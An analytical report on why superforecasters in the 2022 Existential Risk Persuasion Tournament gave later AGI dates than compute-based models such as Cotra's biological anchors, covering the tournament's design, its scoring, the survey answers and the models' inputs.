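# Superforecasters' reasons for later AGI dates in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

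## The tournament, its questions about advanced AI, and the dates given

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise, from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence with superforecasters, people who had proved accurate on short-run questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Most of the XPT was about catastrophes, but a few questions were about when AI would reach a stated level of ability. The median superforecaster's answer to the main one was 2060.

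The superforecasters' median was twenty years later than a well-known estimate from the same year. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model that estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody could afford to buy it. Cotra's report defines TAI as software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Her median was 2050 at first, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. XPT participants knew this work, and at least two of their teams discussed it in writing.

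The twenty-year gap is only one measure of the disagreement. The XPT and the survey that followed it asked about powerful AI under several definitions, and the superforecasters' answers range from 2060 to nearly "not this century". How much there is to explain depends on which answer one uses and on how well the tournament's design lets readers connect answers to reasons.

### The participants and the four stages

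The tournament had 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Rose Hadshar co-wrote with FRI, divides them into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers are probably swapped. Hadshar's companion post on AI risk repeats the split but reports that 88 superforecasters answered a single question, which is possible with 89 superforecasters but not with 80. Only a minority of the experts worked on AI, and about 30 of them answered the questions on AI catastrophe.

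The superforecasters had earned that title by accurately forecasting such things as the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold, usually over a year or two. Hadshar says it is unclear whether that skill carries over to technical subjects or to dates decades away. The first results do not settle the question, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate when FRI scored the XPT's early questions in 2025.

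The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited figures from the full XPT report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter guessed that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues. Nobody has tested that guess, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the expert median as the field's view in 2022. It does not affect the superforecasters' median.

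In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview, FRI's research director describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, FRI combined the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued on the same team and revised again. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts, adds that every superforecaster group merged with an expert group, so no team consisted of superforecasters alone from the third stage on.

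According to Clancy, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, though the effort was uneven. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one participant recalls spending about ninety minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for the subject and wanted calls. FRI reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

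The superforecasters' views on AI timing converged during the tournament. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their median estimates for advanced AI fell by 38%, and that the spread of their answers to a second AI question fell by 42%. Among the AI experts, these spreads grew by 35% and 207%, respectively. The expert figures come from nine and five people, respectively, so one or two participants with strong views could have produced them. The superforecasters' convergence is more robust, but they may have converged either because they absorbed the same evidence or because they moved towards colleagues whose judgement they already trusted.

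The AI forecasts come from far fewer than the full 169 participants. Everyone had to answer the core questions about catastrophe, but each participant received only a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions, with the option to answer more. That is presumably why only 32 to 34 of the 89 superforecasters gave a date for advanced AI.

### What the prizes rewarded

FRI could promise to pay for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030 once the outcomes were known. It could not do this for forecasts about 2060, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

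The idea comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In its basic form, the organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two groups that do not communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the prediction's distance from that median. If all the forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best way to predict its median is to work hard themselves and report what they find.

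Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another's answers may not put in any effort. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and all of them win a prize if their answers match. Matching on zero wins the same prize as matching on 500 million, and nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer, so making no effort is a stable outcome. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, only the high-effort answer can win, and both of them have to do the work to find it.

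This repair also assumes, as the authors state, that people who work hard on the question must expect one another to arrive at the same answer. That looks doubtful for AI dates. XPT participants worked for months, and their medians were still fourteen years apart, at 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. With that much disagreement, a participant who wants the prize has to predict how the other group thinks as well as how AI will progress.

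Private knowledge is also a problem, because someone who has read a source that the other group has not seen would lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make this rare: if each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same source, the chance that all fifty miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This calculation fits an obscure article in a foreign language much better than unpublished results inside an AI laboratory, because most people's chances of learning about such results are neither independent nor anywhere near 10%.

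Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. In a randomised study, Karger and colleagues found that people under reciprocal scoring forecast about as accurately as people scored against real outcomes, and that both groups beat a control group with no accuracy incentive. A later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), calls the results very promising but points out that the respondents were predicting a separately recruited panel of superforecasters. This is closer to scoring people against a proxy for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. In the second study, superforecasters ranked COVID-19 policies. The review judges that this study only demonstrates how the method would run, because it has no observable outcome. Neither study involved forecasts anywhere near decades ahead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov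 and Tetlock, argues for the whole programme but allows that its gains in information might be modest and extend no further than one to five years.

The XPT also changed the procedure in a way that weakened the link between the financial incentive and the 2060 figure. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions, while the published medians were calculated from participants' own forecasts. For the distant years, the incentive therefore affected the medians indirectly, by giving everyone a reason to think the question through.

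Superforecasters did better than experts on the reciprocal score, and Hadshar reports that they also tended to be more sceptical of fast progress. The score is weak evidence that their later dates are more accurate, because their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equal at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have argued with one another for years, so they could have gained this advantage just by knowing each other's views.

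The Forecasting Research Institute also offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted their peers accurately. Because of these bonuses, participants left a large written record, which Karger estimates at more than five million words.

### What the written rationales can prove

FRI asked each team to summarize the main arguments for higher and lower forecasts that had come up in its discussions. These summaries are the rationales that Hadshar's posts quote. They are the best available evidence of why the dates were late, but they are seriously limited because they report what a team discussed and seldom show who held a view, how many agreed, or whether an argument changed anyone's forecast.

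The quotations on AI timing come from nine teams, numbered 336 to 344, and are not labeled as coming from superforecasters or experts. Participants wrote rationales at every stage. If these summaries date from the third stage or later, which would fit the spread of opinion in some of them, each one mixes the two groups. Team 341 included a few people who expected advanced AI within a decade and others who, according to the summary, took the long view and pointed to 75 years of optimistic predictions. Team 344 gave an argument alongside forecasts of 55% for AGI by 2030 and 100% by 2050, which are far from the superforecasters' median.

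A few lines name a participant but don't show whether that person was a superforecaster. Team 343 reports that Sclmlw believes the last 5% of the problem will be much harder than the first 95%. Team 342 credits two others, Chris Fong and SnapDragon, with an argument against giving much weight to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk.

Counting how often an argument appears would not help much. A tally would count one of team 336's arguments twice, because the team used nearly the same passage, on the view that computation alone will not produce AGI, under two different questions. Some of the material on timing comes from questions about AI catastrophe, where a participant might forecast low because AI will arrive late or because it will arrive and do little harm. Hadshar also notes that two passages from team 341 were wrongly tagged as arguments for lower forecasts.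 One calls the results of text and image models more impressive than most people had imagined, and the other lists published forecasts, including one of about 50% by 2060. A summary also includes any argument that somebody raised. Team 336's suggestion that humanity may live in a simulation whose operators would block AGI is listed among the reasons for later dates in the same way as an argument that half the team found decisive.

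Occasionally a rationale ties a reason to numbers. Team 337 remarked that predictions of the future "tend to be wildly optimistic" and offered this in support of forecasts near 0% by 2030, between 15% and 40% by 2050, and around 70% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians on that question were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. This shows that someone in the tournament went from a poor record of past predictions to roughly the median forecast, though it does not prove that the median superforecaster reasoned this way. For most of the other reasons, there is no written record of anyone using them to reach a forecast near the median.

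### The four-part test behind the date 2060

The 2060 median comes from a question about when "the first unified AI system" meeting four criteria would be trained, tested and publicly known. The system had to reliably pass an adversarial Turing test, a two-hour conversation in which human judges actively try to tell it from a person. It also had to answer questions competently across many fields and do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a standard set of programming exercises. Finally, it had to learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game that is notoriously hard for learning programs, in the equivalent of no more than 100 hours of play. In this report, "advanced AI" means only a system that meets all four criteria.

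The table gives the medians Hadshar reports for this question and the others discussed below, and the number of people each median is based on. "All experts" covers every field in the tournament, including AI.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120), n = 32–34 | 2046 (2029–2097), n = 23–24 | 2046 (2029–2100), n = 9 |
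| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 20.5% / 74.8%, n = 27–32 | 3% / 45.5% / 85%, n = 12–15 | 9% / 46% / 87%, n = 5 |
| AGI by 2070 (postmortem survey) | 13%, n = 78 | 25%, n = 59 | 20%, n = 23 |
| TAI by 2070, defined by economic growth (postmortem survey) | 3.8%, n = 78 | 16%, n = 58 | 15%, n = 23 |
| Same growth threshold by 2100 (postmortem survey) | 3%, n = 78 | 10%, n = 58 | 5%, n = 23 |

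The interval around the superforecasters' median of 2060 is very wide. Participants gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the figures appear to be the group medians of each. If so, a typical superforecaster saw a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2035 and a 5% chance that it would still not exist in 2120. Cotra's median of 2040 is earlier than theirs but well inside that range.

The dates may be late partly because of the test itself. One system has to meet all four criteria, and nobody in industry was aiming at that combination. Team 336 expected that the world might have to wait for a much more capable system that happened to pass all four tests, and that proving it could win at Montezuma's Revenge "might not be top priority" for its makers. Team 338 thought the second and third criteria, question answering and coding, were likely to be met sooner than the others, and worried that researchers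 might move on to another game. A forecaster who reasons this way can expect the abilities some years before the date they give, though the rationales include no estimate of how many.

The comparison with Metaculus, a public forecasting site, suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Metaculus ran two AGI questions with similar criteria. Hadshar judges the XPT's test to be harder than the site's "weak" version and easier than its "strong" one, which has further requirements. On 31 October 2022, the day the XPT closed, the site's medians were 2028 for the weak version and 2040 for the strong. If both groups had held the same views, the superforecasters' date would have fallen between those two, but it was twenty years later than the strong version's median. This comparison is in some respects cleaner than the one with Cotra, because the tests are similar, and the gap is the same size.

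Machine-learning researchers, however, had given dates similar to the superforecasters' in earlier surveys. Hadshar lists three surveys from 2017 to 2019, with medians of 2061, 2068 and 2060. The researchers were forecasting human-level machine intelligence, roughly the point where machines outperform people at every task. That is a higher bar than the XPT's four tests, so they would presumably have given earlier dates on the XPT's question.

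### Whether Nick Bostrom affirms AGI

The XPT also asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The definition of AGI in this question depends on Bostrom's judgement, and a "yes" requires both that AGI exists and that he says so. Team 343 listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles.

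A straight line through the superforecasters' medians of 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100 crosses 50% in about 2077, seventeen years after their median date for advanced AI. They evidently thought Bostrom would require more than the ability to converse and play Atari. For the full group of experts, the same calculation gives about 2056, ten years after their date for advanced AI.

The groups' forecasts for 2100 are fairly close, at 74.8% and 85%. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of well-regarded forecasters, gave a similar 81% chance that AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2100. They gave 31% for 2030, while the superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom's affirmation by then at 1%. Most superforecasters did not think AGI improbable in the long run, but they doubted it would come in the next few decades. The relevant parts of their rationales are therefore their reasons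 for expecting a delay.

### The survey after the tournament

Between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI sent participants a postmortem survey, and 78 superforecasters answered its questions on AI timing. FRI asked directly about AGI and TAI, which the tournament had addressed only indirectly. It defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI brings about an equally profound transformation. It defined TAI as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, far above the usual growth of a few per cent a year. This definition of TAI differs from Cotra's.

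In the survey, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and TAI 3.8%. During the tournament, the members of this group who had answered the Bostrom question gave a 21% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2050. The group's survey forecast for AGI was lower even though it allowed twenty more years.

Part of the drop must come from the definition. A machine can pass for a person in a two-hour chat, or satisfy a philosopher, long before it can do every job more cheaply than a human. Survey participants were also unpaid and did not work in teams, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered. One comparison suggests that these differences mattered little. FRI asked about 15% growth by 2100 in both settings, and the superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. If the lack of prizes and teammates had made them careless or gloomy, the effect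 should have appeared there. Outside news is also an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, early in the survey period, and that would have pushed people towards earlier dates.

The experts' answers to the repeated question were much less stable. Five AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 25% for such growth by 2100, while 23 AI experts in the survey gave a median of 5%. With so few people, a median can change a lot when the membership changes. The AI experts' figures on the Bostrom question also come from five people, so they call for the same caution.

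### Answers that do not fit together

Hadshar points out that some of the survey answers contradict each other. The superforecasters' median probability of a year with more than 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 (rounded to 3.8% above) and 3% by 2100. The probability by 2100 cannot be lower, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. Some of the 78 people must have given a lower figure for 2100 than for 2070, because otherwise the group's median for 2100 would have been at least as high as its median for 2070. The experts' medians fell further, from 16% by 2070 to 10% by 2100 for the full group, and from 15% to 5% for the AI experts.

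For the superforecasters, the inconsistency is less than one percentage point, and it mostly shows that the difference between 3% and 4% in forecasts like these is too small to rely on. A second inconsistency is more troubling because it concerns the middle of the scale. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI will arise within the next 50 years, that is, by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference of nine or ten people out of 78. Among experts, the corresponding shares were 36% and 61%.

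The two answers might differ because respondents took "AGI" more loosely in a statement to agree with than in a question that spells out full substitution for human labour, or because they ticked "agree" for something they considered only quite likely. Either way, a fair number of careful forecasters moved from one side of even odds to the other when the format changed. The 13% is therefore less firm than it looks. It comes from a skewed spread of opinion in which about a quarter of the group thought AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not.

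The superforecasters' median date is 20 years later than Cotra's 2040 on the four-part test and about 37 years later on Bostrom's affirmation. On the survey's AGI question the gap is unknown, because their 50% date is after 2070 and the survey did not ask how long after. The median superforecaster did not expect growth above 15% this century. None of these targets exactly matches Cotra's, since she defines TAI by an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, not by performance on tasks such as Atari games.

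The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but gave explosive economic growth less than a 4% chance by 2070. Explosive growth would require more capable systems than those described in the advanced AI question, so some of the difference reflects the further technical progress needed. But much of it plausibly reflects the time between developing AI and seeing its effects on the economy. A forecaster can accept everything that a model of training costs predicts and still expect the world to change slowly.

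## How compute-requirement models arrive at a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) sets out the best-known model of training costs. Its forecast date is the year in which the computation somebody can afford probably first exceeds the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI). Both amounts are measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

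*Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report by the AI-trends research group Epoch AI, explains why she based her forecast on computation. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only once researchers could run them on far bigger computers. Computation is also easier to measure than data or ideas, which have no agreed unit. And training one very large model is roughly how companies already build their best systems. Because this is a brute-force method, the year it becomes affordable is something like a latest date for TAI, unless something other than computation causes a delay.

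### The formula

The calculation fits on one line:

P(t) = Pr[ R ≤ G(t) × S(t) × A(t) ]

P(t) is the probability that somebody can afford to train a transformative model by year t. The other symbols are:

- R is the number of FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so the modeller gives a probability distribution for it, the training requirements distribution.
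- G(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys in year t.
- S(t) is the number of dollars spent on computation for the largest training run in year t.
- A(t) is the factor by which algorithmic progress has cut the requirement since 2020. If A is 10, a result that took 10^30 FLOP in 2020 takes 10^29.

G times S is the computation that the largest training run actually uses. Multiplying by A gives what forecasters call effective compute, the amount that would be needed with 2020 algorithms to achieve the same result. P(t) is the share of the distribution for R that lies below this effective compute.

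In Cotra's version, each of the three growth terms follows a trend up to a limit. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP by 2025, and that amount to double every 2.5 years until it had grown about a millionfold. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years.

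By 2050, ten doublings bring compute per dollar to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and is about $500 billion in 2050, which buys about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If the requirement has halved every three years since 2020, better algorithms multiply this by about 1,000, so effective compute is about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. The rest of the forecast depends on the probability that R is below that.

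### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra based her estimate of R on biology because the human brain is an existing example of general intelligence. But "the computation it took to train a brain" can mean very different things.

One of Cotra's anchors, the lifetime anchor, bases the compute needed for training on the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. Her central estimate is that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and she assumes a person takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplies by about 1,000, partly because machines have needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of the video game StarCraft.

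One could also count the evolution that produced the brain as part of its training. For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since neurons appeared. She assumes the average ancestor had about the computing power of a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

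Three more anchors take only the brain's speed from biology and estimate the rest from machine learning. For these neural network anchors, Cotra uses the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra sets F at about 10^16, ten times the brain's rate, because she expects human engineers to produce somewhat less efficient designs than evolution did. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and her central estimate of 3 × 10^14 is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K and α are constants that describe how the number of training examples a network needs grows with its size.

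H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A program that answers customer-service calls can learn something from almost every word, so its horizon may be close to a second. If a model has to learn to master new skills over several months, each training example could take months of subjective time. Training compute is proportional to H, and Cotra considered values from one second to 32 years plausible, a range of nine orders of magnitude. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split the range into short, medium and long horizons.

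The sixth anchor, the genome anchor, uses the same formula but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Its horizon is a year or more, on the theory that the model must learn something evolution selected for over whole generations.

The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's guide and the weights from Cotra's report.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
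|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, genome-sized parameter count, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
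| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like speed, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude because the anchors are based on different assumptions about what engineers would have to do. The lifetime anchor would be right if they could build something that learns about as efficiently as a child, and the evolution anchor if they had to repeat the search that produced the child's brain.

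Cotra also assigned no probability to compute requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, and she argued that if so little computation could produce a transformative model, some company would already have built one. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

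Critics have found some of the anchors strange, especially the nematodes. However, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result.

Cotra also said how much doubt about deep learning she considered reasonable. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network or something needing less computation would work with 2020 methods, and wrote that she could understand someone putting it nearer one third. She gave a 10% chance that even the computation in the evolution anchor would not be enough, and thought 25% defensible but not 50%. One of her arguments was that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than her estimate for one second of evolution, so if machine learning were no more efficient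 than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

In the rough calculation for 2050, effective compute of 2 × 10^35 FLOP is above the medians of four anchors that together have 65% of the weight, but each of those distributions has a tail above that level. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's full calculation gives a probability of TAI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Part of the remaining 22% comes from Cotra's assumption that TAI is impossible this century if it requires more compute than the evolution anchor.

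### Why Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040

In 2020, Cotra's overall median for TAI was also 2050, because no other approach led her to a date far from the model's. In August 2022, during the XPT, she moved her median to 2040 and gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

One reason was a correction to G. She had based her price on an older chip, on the rental rates small customers pay, and on the assumption that training runs use only a third of a chip's capacity. Correcting all three cut her estimate of the 2020 price of computation nearly tenfold. At her own growth rates, a tenfold drop brings the crossing point forward by only about four years, so most of the ten-year change must have had other causes.

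Much of the change came from a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model would only need to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems would quickly help to build the rest. She thought a model might learn this narrower task without first learning how to pick up unfamiliar skills efficiently. The need to learn that first had been her main reason for expecting long horizons, so she gave more weight to short ones, including the possibility that training would take little more compute than scaling up a language model to the size of a brain.

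She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research money and early AI systems to do some of the research, so the inputs could grow faster than their past trends. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two more years, when it might have stalled. However, a fall in technology share prices made her think a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was less likely.

Commenters noticed that Cotra's new probabilities rose by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly if TAI had not arrived by then. The probability in her 2020 model also slows, though later, rising by almost two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by about 0.6 a year in the second half of the century. Once spending reaches its ceiling, nearly all further progress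 has to come from better chips and algorithms.

### The Direct Approach

In May 2023, seven months after the XPT closed, Epoch published the Direct Approach model. It still compares required compute with affordable compute, but it estimates R from neural scaling laws rather than from biology.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human writing. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. As training computation grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve towards a floor, which exists because human writing is never fully predictable. A scaling law is an equation for that curve.

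The distance between a model's loss and the floor also determines how much text an ideal judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the distance is 0.01 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token, a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln(100), or about 4.6 nats of evidence, which takes about 460 tokens. If the distance is 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens. The forecaster can choose a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper, calculate how close to the floor a model must come to pass as human over that length, and find the necessary FLOP on the curve. Epoch also allows for human judges being less perceptive than an ideal one.

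The result is meant as an upper bound on R, since a model that could write an entire paper the way a scientist does could presumably do the scientist's work, and there may be ways to train such a model with less compute. The method avoids guessing how efficient engineers are compared with evolution. But the curve must hold far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it, and someone still has to choose the length of text, which affects the result much as the horizon length does in Cotra's model.

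With Epoch's default inputs, Hadshar reports a median date for TAI of 2036 and probabilities of 70% by 2050, 76% by 2070 and 80% by 2100. These are averages over five runs, because the output varies slightly between runs. The default inputs assume that recent trends in spending and algorithms continue, and Epoch warned that the output was not its staff's overall view. The model's earlier date reflects both newer data on those trends and a different estimate of R.

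### The premises

To read either model's output as a forecast of TAI, one has to accept four premises.

1. **Inputs keep growing at the stated rates.** The formula turns a requirement into a date only through G, S and A, so slower growth in any of them means a later date. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was mostly a wrapper around one assumption, that chips would keep improving as they had under Moore's law.

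2. **Enough compute, with ordinary algorithmic progress, suffices.** R has to be finite and within reach, and no missing idea may stand between a very large training run and a transformative model. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covers part of this doubt, and a sceptic would make it much larger.

3. **Trends in inputs are a better guide than the calendar record of failure.** People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s and have so far been wrong, and this record appears nowhere in the formula. A forecaster who starts from it can reach a later date without disputing any figure for chips or spending.

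4. **Affordability approximates arrival and impact.** P(t) is the probability that somebody could pay for the training run. For TAI to arrive in that year, somebody must also decide to pay, have the necessary data, succeed without much delay and put the model to work throughout the economy.

The fourth premise bears most directly on the survey answers about economic growth. In her report, Cotra describes the arrival of a transformative model as raising annual world growth from about 3% to about 30%. The postmortem survey's threshold was lower, at 15%, and the superforecasters still thought growth was very unlikely to reach it.

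According to Epoch AI, Cotra argues that her model overstates the probability of TAI in the near term, because obstacles it leaves out, such as regulation, could cause delays. She also argues that it understates the probability in the long term, because researchers will probably find routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Her report does not try to model outside events that would stop AI research.

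Cotra's caveat about the near term gives a sceptic grounds for moving some probability from the 2030s to later decades. Her caveat about the long term makes it harder to justify a very low probability for the whole century, because she thinks the true figure for 2100 should be above 78%. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2100, as judged by Bostrom, was 74.8%, which is close to the model's output. Their 3% for explosive growth by 2100 is far below it, and neither caveat would lead to a figure that low.

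*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the model, which is to set limits on when TAI might come. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it while helping to run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for this purpose. The calculation is better suited to this than to giving 2050 as a precise estimate. A distribution that spans thirteen orders of magnitude can make a confident "not this century" hard to defend, but the exact year in which P(t) reaches 50% depends heavily on the growth rates.

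### Models since 2023

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs against Epoch's data and found that the largest error was in algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Growth of ten orders of magnitude takes about eighteen years at the expected rate and just under ten years at the measured rate. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030.

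Cotra's 2020 model and the Direct Approach are therefore outdated, but they remain useful for understanding what the superforecasters disagreed with in 2022. A prominent current model of the same type is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It also forecasts when effective compute will reach a required level, but it bases that level on the measured performance of existing AI systems. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is narrower than TAI. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is close to the lower bar that Cotra adopted in 2022.

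The original version based the compute requirement on task lengths. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the coding tasks a system can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The forecasters related this time horizon to effective compute, chose a horizon long enough for an Automated Coder, and calculated the compute needed to reach it. By mid-2026 they saw large weaknesses in the method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how fast the horizon lengthens as effective compute grows.

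Their mid-2026 update therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up that company's software engineers. The update takes a weighted average of all three methods, with the most weight on uplift.

The project also offers a simple version of the uplift method that readers can work by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in mid-2026 (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

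The present uplift is the least certain of these numbers. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of fourfold. A METR study had measured only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The same calculation gives a date in the second half of 2027 if it starts from fourfold, and early 2030 if it starts from 1.04. If the doubling time stays at five months, this wide disagreement about the present uplift changes the date by less than three years.

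Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, though he had guessed the parameters for each himself. His colleague Brendan Halstead's version of the full model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The model then forecasts when AI will match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The 2026 update slowed that loop somewhat, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The forecasters also made explicit that all their dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

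## Forecasts of training spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency

The first premise of a compute-requirement model is that its inputs keep growing at the rates the modeller assumes. Three XPT questions covered roughly those inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. They forecast spending on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050 (Question 46), the lowest price of a given amount of processing speed in the same years (Question 47), and how efficiently researchers would be able to train an image classifier by 2024 and 2030 (Question 48).

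Hadshar converted the median answers into the units of Cotra's model and later compared them with the default inputs of Epoch's Direct Approach.

| Input | Superforecasters (2022) | Cotra | Direct Approach (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) | $60 million (2023) |
| Growth in that cost | Doubles every 8.4 years | Doubles every 2.5 years | 34% to 91% a year |
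| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10^17 (2024) | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | – |
| Price of computation | Halves every 4.1 years | Halves every 2.5 years | – |
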